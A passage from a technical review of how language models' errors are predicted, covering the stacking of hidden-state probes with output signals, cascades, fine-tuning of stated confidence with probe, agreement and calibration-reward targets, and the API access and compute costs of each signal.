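| Open recall | Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, with full response text | Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

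All the 95% intervals for the gains exclude zero. The gains are smallest on the recall task, the only one with all three signals, even though the probe does best there on its own.

Adding the probe barely helped because the other features left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, and the same identifiers appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise which were fake. All five blocks together reached 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.0111. A better way of extracting the hidden states raised the probe's AUROC from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain from adding the probe grew only to 0.0043.

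The tasks look much more alike when the probe's gains are measured as a share of the remaining gap to a score of 1. On recall, the probe closed about 14% of that gap for both models. On multiple choice, it closed 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama when the full response was included.

Li and colleagues planned to retest Qwen with no identifier shared between training and test data, but couldn't because prompts and identifiers were so interlinked that 99% of the records formed one connected group. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, with new labels and hidden states for each block. The output-only AUROC fell to 0.809 and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.0285, which supports the ceiling explanation. However, the combined AUROC of 0.838 was only slightly above the probe's 0.832, so the output information added little to the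 probe on these less familiar identifiers.

The gain from adding hidden states also depends on how good the output detector is. Llama explained its multiple-choice answers at length, and giving the detector that text cut the gain by about a third. When the researchers removed token scores and agreement, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257, but the combined AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A paper that reported only the second gain would make hidden states look about nine times as valuable.

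For Qwen on multiple choice, the block with token scores and agreement reached 0.8256 alone, slightly higher than the five-block stack, which makes it the stronger baseline. The gain over that block is 0.023.

### Fixed averages and learned weights

The simplest combinations, such as Tan and colleagues' average of probes on two models, use fixed weights and need no labels, or only enough to set one or two weights. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) combined stated confidence with sampling consistency in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With two samples, the combination improved AUROC by up to 0.12 on average and beat either signal alone, even when that signal used many more samples. The two signals complemented each other most in maths. Part of the gain may come from stated confidence breaking ties, since two samples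 can only agree or disagree.

Fixed weights are risky when a signal is useless. *AB-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, gives most of the weight (0.7) to the model's certainty and some to the similarity between the answer and the evidence. The similarity score didn't work, because the similarity between a two-word answer and a long passage is a poor measure of whether the passage supports the answer. In the worked example, a useless signal with a weight of 0.3 would lower the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.835.

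Learned weights can avoid this, but learning them requires labels. *Confidently Wrong* stacked a probe with three token log-probability scores and P(True) on questions about company filings. The last column shows agreement among eight samples, which wasn't included in the stack.

| Question set | Model | Probe | Output signals, stacked | Probe and output signals | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
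| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.786 | 0.705 | 0.794 | 0.651 |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.749 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| FinQA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| TAT-QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| TAT-QA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

Adding the output signals to the probe improved results in five of the six cases, by 0.008 to 0.030, but in three cases agreement alone beat the combination. The study left agreement out of the combination because measuring it requires eight extra answers per question, so the study doesn't show how well all the signals would work together.

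Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, did combine a correctness probe with semantic entropy, using a logistic regression on the two scores. They tested four small models on three question sets. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
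| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Across all three sets, the combination beat both semantic entropy and the probe in only 5 of 12 cases. In the other seven, it did better than the probe but worse than semantic entropy.

Overlapping errors don't seem to explain this. One can put the TriviaQA AUROCs and the reported correlations into the formula, after removing the part of each correlation that arises because both scores track correctness. This predicts roughly 0.92 for Qwen, close to the actual 0.910, but 0.91 for Llama, well above 0.863. (The prediction is rough because many answers tie at an entropy of zero, which is far from a normal distribution.)

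A more likely cause is that the researchers trained the probe and the combiner on the same 700 questions. A probe predicts errors more accurately on the questions it was trained on than on new ones, so the combiner gives it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call it mild, but on medical questions Ministral's combination scored 0.628, compared with 0.772 for semantic entropy alone. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern across the seven cases is what an overweighted probe would produce.

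The usual remedy is to split the training questions into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The combiner then learns from those scores. Li and colleagues and *Confidently Wrong* both did this.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, have the model combine the signals instead of using learned weights. They sample several answers, group them by meaning, and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question, adding "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option containing its original answer. This combines sampling with P(True), and without the samples it reduces to ordinary P(True). On TriviaQA, AUROC across seven models ranged from 0.924 to 0.940 for the full method, 0.874 to 0.914 without the grouping, and 0.737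 to 0.890 without the samples.

### Cascades

A cascade scores every answer with a method that needs little compute, such as a probe, and uses a more compute-intensive method, such as sampling, only when the first score is unclear. Drawing ten samples for each of 1,000 questions takes 10,000 extra answers, while sampling only the 300 questions with the least certain probe scores takes 3,000.

Two studies of monitoring tested ways to choose which cases a probe should pass to a monitor that needs more compute, though neither study was about wrong answers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) passed on the conversations with probe scores near the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. This consistently beat passing on those with the highest or lowest scores. If a model is right 90% of the time, though, the answer with the median score is probably right, so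 the median is a poor guide to uncertainty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passed on cases in a band around the probe's decision threshold. Widening the band beyond a certain point raised the error rate, so the second monitor made some decisions worse.

Sampling could also raise the score of an error that a model repeats. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to both "Caerleon" and "Barry Lancet", the two wrong trivia answers from earlier, so the cascade samples both questions. Agreement is 29/30 for "Caerleon" and 4/30 for "Barry Lancet", and averaging it with the probe's score gives 0.73 and 0.32. The cascade now flags "Barry Lancet" as a likely error, but it gives "Caerleon" a higher score than before sampling.

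Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tried the opposite order, using only signals from the output. Their gated method draws the samples first, so it doesn't reduce the amount of sampling. It then uses semantic entropy if the samples have more than one meaning and a classifier on token probabilities if they all agree. Many of the wrong answers go to the classifier, because the samples all agreed on 39% to 99% of them, depending on the dataset.

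The gated method did badly on some sets. For GPT-5.4, its AUROC was 0.409 on one of the seven and 0.435 on another. One weakness is that the branches use different scales, and the method does nothing to make their scores comparable. With ordinary semantic entropy, a nine-to-one split among ten samples scores 0.33, while a unanimous answer with an estimated 40% chance of being wrong scores 0.40 and ranks as riskier.

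Pawar and colleagues also tested stacking, which uses both kinds of signal for every question, and CoCoA, a fixed formula that multiplies an answer's token uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples. Stacking was best in nearly half of the model-dataset combinations. For GPT-5.4, methods that use no training labels led or tied on six of the seven datasets. The datasets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and the best method's interval always overlapped a competitor's, so these rankings are weak evidence that any one method is best.

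### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a strong baseline as well as separate data for the combiner, and the obvious baseline is the best single signal. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) stacked four detectors based on hidden states and reported a gain in AUROC from 0.915 to 0.956 on HaluBench, a question-answering set. But one of the four detectors scored 0.966 by itself. The combination lost 0.031 on TruthfulQA, perhaps because all four detectors used the same hidden states. It gained 0.431 on a medical set, but the prompts contained both the correct and the false answer, so the researchers rightly disregard that result.

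The baseline should also include how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty.

There is little evidence on how well combined signals work on unfamiliar data. *Confidently Wrong* trained its probe on one of the two financial sets and tested it on the other, but didn't do the same with the stack. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, which usually left it below the output signals. A combiner that had learned to rely on the probe would probably get worse too, since its weights reflect how good the probe was on familiar questions. Cao and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Qwen2.5-32B, using a probe trained to predict their combined score instead of correctness. It matched an ordinary correctness probe on familiar data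 and had a much better Brier score on unfamiliar data, though better calibration alone could explain that.

The last requirement is to test the combination on a decision it might improve, because a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions. Phillips and colleagues set cut-offs aimed at a target error rate of between 5% and 30% among accepted answers, then measured how far the actual rate was from the target in either direction. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the combination ranked answers better than semantic entropy did but missed the target by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 for semantic entropy. For Ministral, the combination ranked answers worse than semantic entropy did but came closer to the target, missing it by 2.9 points compared with 3.6.

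*Confidently Wrong* tested ways to choose which answers a human should review. A reviewer who could check 20% of Qwen's FinQA answers would catch 37% of the errors by following P(True), 45% by following the probe, and 45% by following a two-stage policy. The policy selected some answers because they looked least certain from the output and the rest because the probe rated them worst. Across the three models, it caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more of the errors than the probe alone when 20% of answers were checked, with intervals that included zero. For Llama, it caught only 16% of the wrong answers that the model had repeated in all eight samples, compared with 26% for the probe, because most of the answers it selected already looked uncertain.

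## Training models to state what their hidden states encode

A combined score still requires running a probe or sampling extra answers every time the model answers a question. Researchers can instead use these signals once, to fine-tune the model so that its stated confidence better predicts its errors. Users then need only an ordinary text interface. Ji and colleagues showed that steering can also change how certain a model sounds, but someone has to apply it each time the model runs.

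Most of these methods need a target, which is the number the model should have stated for each training answer. For example, Qwen3-14B stated 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, but the correct answer is Glasgow. Suppose its answer is York in 12 of 20 samples and Glasgow in the other eight.

| Source of the target | Target for "York" | Graded answers |
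|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 66 | Needed to train the probe |
| Agreement among samples | 60 | Not needed |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Often near 100 after a chain of thought | Not needed |
| Share of samples that are correct | 40 | Needed |
| Correctness of this answer | 0 | Needed |

(The probe's score is real and the sample counts are invented.)

### Probe scores as targets

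Xi and colleagues call their method probe-guided self-distillation. It has five steps:

1. They sample 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question, at a temperature of 1.5 instead of the 0.6 they use for testing.
2. A probe scores each response from the hidden state just before the answer.
3. They overwrite the stated confidence with that score, both at the end of the response and wherever the chain of thought gives a number. The York response changes from 85 to 66, and the rest of its text stays the same.
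4. They filter for coherent wording, since a response that says "definitely true" shouldn't end with a confidence of 35. Starting with the response whose score is closest to the question's average, they discard any with several or inconsistent confidence numbers. Another model rates how well the wording fits the new number, and the first response to get full marks goes into the training set.
5. They fine-tune the model's base checkpoint on 10,000 of these responses. For Qwen, they give the confidence tokens extra weight so that the much longer reasoning doesn't drown them out.

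A variant labels each response with the probe's average score over all 20 samples for that question. This suits the probe, which distinguishes between questions much better than between answers to the same question.

The table shows Qwen's average results on the three factual sets that weren't used for training. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the final confidence directly on correctness, using a version of the Brier score.

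| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic rescaling, fitted on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of correct samples | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Fine-tuned on agreement | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuned on each answer's probe score | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
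| Fine-tuned on the question's average probe score | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Fine-tuning without overwriting the numbers gave an ECE of 0.522, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new labels. For Ministral-3-8B, ECE fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with answer-level labels and to 0.089 with question-level labels.

If Qwen always stated its average accuracy on each set, its Brier score would be about 0.17. The models trained on probe scores beat that, but those trained on agreement or on the share of correct samples don't. The original probe averages an ECE of 0.056 and an AUROC of 0.814 on these sets, so fine-tuning transfers most but not all of the probe's advantage.

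*ConfTuner* has the best AUROC and Brier score of the seven and ranks answers about as well as the probe itself, without a hidden-state target. This result, from a single training run, is evidence against the idea that the model needs a probe's help. Its stated confidence is less consistent, though. About 22% of responses also state a confidence in the chain of thought, and in 28% of those the final number differs by more than 20 points. With probe labels, that happens in 0.1% of cases, because Xi and colleagues rewrite both numbers together.

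### Why less accurate labels taught better

Training on the probe's labels worked better than training on the share of correct samples, even though the probe's labels are worse estimates of accuracy. When Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, the probe's labels had a root-mean-square error of 0.255 as estimates of accuracy on the training questions, compared with 0.066 for the share of correct samples. Yet the model trained on the probe's labels had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.109 and 0.783 for the model trained on the share of correct samples.

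To find out why, they tested the order of the labels separately from their values. One hybrid set of labels kept the order given by the share of correct samples but used the probe's less extreme values. It halved ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.096 to 0.047, but barely changed it on the unfamiliar sets (0.228 and 0.233). The other used the probe's order with the original values and lowered ECE on the unfamiliar sets to 0.145. The probe's advantage therefore comes mostly from how it ranks the training answers.

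Their explanation is that the probe's ranking is easier for a model to learn. The probe computes its score from a hidden state, so a pattern links the input to the label. The share of correct samples also reflects variation that the hidden state doesn't encode, such as whether the model happens to store one obscure fact and not a similar one. A model can memorise that variation for training questions but can't apply it to new ones. In line with this, the fine-tuned models fitted labels in the probe's order more closely. About 92% of the difference in Brier score between the second hybrid and the share-of-correct labels came from questions the model almost never gets right.

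That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the labels have to come from hidden states. A classifier trained only on the question's words would also smooth out variation it couldn't predict. Fine-tuning on that classifier's scores would be a good control, because equally good results would mean smoothing matters more than access to the model's internals.

The fine-tuned model also inherits the probe's failure to detect some errors. Xi and colleagues asked each MMLU question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every confidence source they tested, and the probe's average was 0.67.

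*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), a companion to the agreement study described below, also used probe scores as targets. Jon-Paul Cacioli used LoRA to fine-tune eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At 7 to 32 billion parameters, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers 91% to 115% as well as the probe did. At 70 billion, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.797.

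The result at 70 billion parameters came from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, not from the number the model wrote. Those probabilities worked in cases where the written number failed, which is useful, but this method again requires access to token probabilities.

### Predicting a later probe's score

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also used a probe as the teacher, but left the language model unchanged. Kale first trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct from hidden states after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from hidden states before the answer. The second predictor can score a question before the model answers it.

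| Questions | AUROC, ordinary probe before the answer | AUROC, distilled predictor | AUROC, probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap when calculated from these averages over five open models. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps from calculating the share closed for each model and then averaging those shares.

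The second predictor can't use anything that first appears in the answer, so the gain must come from better training targets. For a borderline question, a probability such as 0.7 is a more informative and less noisy target than a label of right or wrong. The claim that 25 examples are enough to beat an ordinary probe relies on a teacher that had already learned from the full training set of up to 1,080 graded answers. The ordinary probe in that comparison had only 25. The distilled predictor transferred between datasets of the same type but did much worse between different types, such as factual recall and maths.

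### Agreement as a target

Agreement is attractive because researchers can compute it for any number of questions without knowing the answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state something close to it. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turn the number correct into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

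The plan also restricted the data to questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, most of them with all ten samples right, so nearly every target was 95%. The model learned to output 95%, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control with the same targets shuffled among questions reached 0.501. Cacioli removed the filter after the first result was known, and therefore treats the success as exploratory. The result also comes from a single run of one model.

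The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77% were right. These values separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their ECE works out to about 0.18. A probe on the original model's middle layer separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.837.

Accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong training answers probably aren't the main cause, because accuracy fell about as far (to 49.6%) in the filtered version, which had none. MMLU accuracy seemed to rise by 23 points, but the study used different parsers to extract answers from the two versions, and training had changed the response format.

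A more basic problem is that the targets count correct samples rather than measure agreement, so computing them requires the right answers. If a model gave the wrong answer "Caerleon" ten times out of ten, agreement would be 100% but Cacioli's target would be 5%. The study also makes a comparison with ten-sample consistency, for which it reports an AUROC of 0.999. That score has the same flaw, so nobody could compute it for a question whose answer they didn't know.

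The agreement labels in the experiments by Xi and colleagues measure how much a model's sampled answers agree. They did about as well as the share of correct samples for Qwen and clearly better for Ministral, with an ECE on unfamiliar sets of 0.169 versus 0.251. But they still split correct answers with different wordings into separate groups.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) combined agreement labels with a small number of correctness labels. It added LoRA weights and a linear output to Qwen2.5-7B and trained them to predict confidence from the last token of the question. The training target was first the agreement among 20 samples, for over 560,000 questions, and then the share of correct samples, for 1,000 questions. The results below are average AUROCs over five familiar and five unfamiliar sets.

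| Source of confidence | Familiar sets | Unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Training on agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Training on 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Training on all 560,000 correctness labels | 0.862 | 0.858 |

The two-stage method comes close to full supervision with under 0.2% of the labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the familiar sets, agreement was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.554, and so was the model trained on agreement, at 0.544. Training on the labels in the second stage raised the model's AUROC to 0.821, which suggests that a small number of graded questions is enough to teach the model which types of question it gets consistently wrong.

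The first stage also supports the idea that learning can smooth out noisy labels. Agreement measured from only two samples had an AUROC of 0.680 on the familiar sets, while the model Ni and colleagues trained to predict that agreement scored 0.707. Their method scores the question through the added output, and the model never states a number, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence would improve equally.

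### Matching the model's own probabilities

A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its internal confidence without being calibrated. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures faithfulness as the gap between some internal measure of a model's confidence and how decisively the model words its claims. If a model assigns 95% probability to answers that are right half the time, stating 95% confidence is faithful but not calibrated, since calibrated confidence would be 50%.

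In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a model report its own confidence faithfully. They copied the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and replaced the stated confidence with the probability the model gave the answer letter. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the copy to the original.

For Gemma-2-9B, the average gap between the two confidences fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points. But nearly all its values were already between 90% and 100%, so it may simply have learned to state high numbers more often. The gap grew from 23 to 49 points for Mistral-7B and from 39 to 44 for Llama-3.2-3B. These gaps may have grown because preference training rewards a bigger difference in probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and doesn't directly penalise stating a number far from the target.

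The experiment didn't measure whether the new stated confidence predicted errors better. Since post-training tends to make answer probabilities overconfident, a model whose stated confidence matched them perfectly could still mislead its users. The training also changed the models' answers. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 33% to 21%, while Llama's on OpenBookQA rose from 47% to 64%.

### Rewards that make the true probability the best report

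Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target number for each answer. The model produces an answer and a confidence, and a reward formula scores the two together. With the usual reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

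R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Only the squared gap between q and p depends on q, so the model scores highest by reporting q = p. With p = 0.6, for example, reporting 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and reporting 0.9 scores 0.27. An honest report scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

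That last property doesn't hold for every scoring rule. Suppose the reward is 1 + log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The best report is still q = p, but an honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

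*Rewarding Doubt* (2026) does use a logarithmic rule. The problem disappears if the answers are fixed first and only the confidence is trained. A later comparison of reward methods, discussed below, applied the rule this way.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested it on six sets it had not been trained on.

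| Method | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Unfamiliar sets, ECE | Unfamiliar sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, with a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same model, with a separate fine-tuned classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same with the calibration reward (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). The reward clearly improved stated confidence, but its advantage over the probe is less meaningful than it appears, because that probe used the last layer and its AUROC of 0.55 is far below what probes achieve in most other studies. The researchers had also removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so on HotpotQA the model could do well by noticing that information was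 missing.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2q − q² for correct answers and −q² for wrong ones, which is the same formula written differently. On factual questions, training with this reward cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate comparison, supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels left ECE above 0.20 and lowered accuracy, while the reward reduced ECE to 0.036 and raised accuracy.

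### When the model never tries a low number

A reward can only affect confidence levels that the model states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. They call this initial distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior.

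Suppose the model states value i with probability π(i), and doing so earns an average reward u(i). If J is the average over all values, the pressure to state value i more often is

π(i) × (u(i) − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence 98% of the time and 30% confidence the other 2%. Counting only the Brier part of the reward, the expected rewards for the two reports are −0.57 and −0.21, and the model's average is −0.563. The pressure towards stating 30% is therefore 0.02 × (−0.21 + 0.563) = 0.007. If the model stated each value half the time, the pressure would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. Training therefore moves the model towards 30%, but very slowly at first.

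After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. They report that AUROC didn't improve during training, which is hard to reconcile with their benchmark results, where average AUROC on maths rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 afterwards. The narrow range of confidence scores seems to slow learning but not prevent it.

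To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model's best single report for the question doesn't change.

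Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they balanced the data by drawing equal numbers of responses for each target value. They also trained the model's stated confidence on all responses but its reasoning only on correct ones. Cacioli's filter had discarded nearly all the low targets to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This approach keeps low targets and still avoids teaching wrong answers.

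Starting RLCR from this checkpoint lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general questions. Average ECE and AUROC also improved for the four other reward methods tested, but supervised fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612. *RL-ARC* (2026) bases the same kind of reward on the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as the final number.

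### A readout or a new predictor?

Fine-tuning could improve stated confidence by connecting it to a signal the model already had. But training on thousands of graded answers could also build a new error predictor inside the model, much as training a LoRA estimator does. Either change would improve AUROC and ECE on familiar questions.

Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that training repairs how a model states its confidence. Their reward changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the confidence digits and hardly at all during the reasoning. They also compared hidden states at the confidence token before and after training, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged overall. The similarity stayed close to 1, the maximum, in every layer. When they instead trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty midway through its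 reasoning, the late layers changed noticeably, so the measure can detect some effects of training.

It might still miss a new predictor. A linear probe needs only one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and information added along one weak direction would barely change the overall arrangement.

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* tested the idea by patching hidden states at the confidence token. The effect was strong in both directions (91% and 89%), and 83% of answers stayed the same. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. Cacioli interprets this as evidence that training repaired the route from an existing signal to the stated confidence. But the model computes its confidence from the hidden state at that token, so patching there should change the stated confidence wherever the information came from. Some trained models also separated right from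 wrong answers better than the probe used to train them, which suggests that they learned more than the probe detected.

In their main experiment, Xi and colleagues derived the labels from the reasoning model's hidden states but fine-tuned the base checkpoint, which has different weights. The fine-tuned model therefore can't be reading the states that the probe scored, though it may have similar ones because the two models are closely related. Fine-tuning the reasoning model itself also worked, with an ECE of 0.135 on unfamiliar sets. Still, the probe was trained on graded answers, so its labels contain information about which questions are associated with errors. Given this and the results of *ConfTuner*, the more likely explanation is that fine-tuning produces a new predictor that draws partly on existing features.

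Two experiments could separate these two possibilities more clearly. Researchers could freeze every layer up to the one the probe uses and train only the layers above it. The hidden states the probe scored would not change, so if stated confidence still improved, the later layers must be extracting information that was already there. Researchers could also shift the hidden state along the probe's direction, before and after fine-tuning, and compare the effect on stated confidence with that of random shifts of the same size.

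Another option is to swap the labels and train Qwen on the scores of a probe on Llama. If Qwen learned as well from these as from its own probe's scores, it would mostly be learning which questions are hard for models in general. The informative questions would be those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, as in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues.

Maths would also be a good test, because the trivia probe ranks Qwen's MATH-500 answers well but scores them far too low. If training on trivia taught a model to use the same signal as the probe, the model should rank its maths answers equally well and be just as underconfident about them. It would have little basis for ranking them if it had learned only which trivia topics it gets wrong.

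## Access, cost and evidence from deployed systems

Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence more accurately requires access to its weights, and using a probe requires its hidden states. Most people who build on a commercial model have access to neither. They send text to the provider's programming interface (API) and get text back, sometimes with token probabilities.

### What providers expose

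Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five. Google offered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped doing so from version 3.0 Pro onward. Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has dropped them from its reasoning endpoints and that no frontier API exposes hidden states. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a request to OpenAI's Astra for token probabilities returned an error message.

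That leaves API users with stated confidence, sampling consistency and whatever they can infer from the text. Even stated confidence can be missing. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Gemini left it out of about half its responses to one kind of prompt.

### The cost of one score

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-number hidden states writes a 300-token answer. Each token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, one per parameter. Measuring consistency across ten samples requires nine more answers, or 2,700 extra tokens. Stating a confidence adds about ten tokens. A linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications, about two million times fewer than a single token takes, because it uses a hidden state the model has already computed.

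Now suppose the model writes an 8,000-token reasoning trace instead. Ten traces take 80,000 tokens, but the other two costs don't change.

| Signal | Extra tokens, 300-token answer | Extra multiplications | Extra tokens, 8,000-token trace | Extra multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 4,096 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Stated confidence | 10 | 80 billion | 10 | 80 billion |
| Agreement among ten answers | 2,700 | 22 trillion | 72,000 | 580 trillion |

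(These are rough figures. They leave out attention, which takes more work per token as the text gets longer.)

Some versions need more computation than the table shows. Semantic entropy also needs up to 90 checks by a second model, two for each of the 45 pairs of answers. A probe that averages hidden states over the whole trace adds up about 33 million numbers, but this is under 1% of the computation needed to generate one token.

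With long traces, it makes sense to draw as few samples as possible. The method of Del and colleagues, which combines stated confidence with two samples, would add about 8,000 tokens here instead of 72,000. The problem is worse for agents, which call a model many times to finish a task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the compute needed for sampling grows with both the number of samples and the number of steps. An agent that takes 50 steps and samples ten responses at each would generate 500 responses.

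The ten samples don't depend on one another, so a provider can generate them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total compute. At 100 tokens per second, one 8,000-token trace takes 80 seconds. Ten in a row take over 13 minutes, while ten in parallel take only as long as the slowest, if there is enough hardware. The customer pays for 80,000 tokens either way.

A probe on the model's own hidden states adds almost no delay, but a probe on a second model can run only after that model has processed the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, this took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, depending on the size of the second model, and the classifier accounted for less than half a millisecond.

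### Labels and upkeep

Most of a probe's cost comes before anyone can use it. Training on N graded answers means generating and grading N answers first, whereas sampling k answers adds k − 1 answers to every question that users ask. The probe therefore starts to save generation after

N / (k − 1) questions

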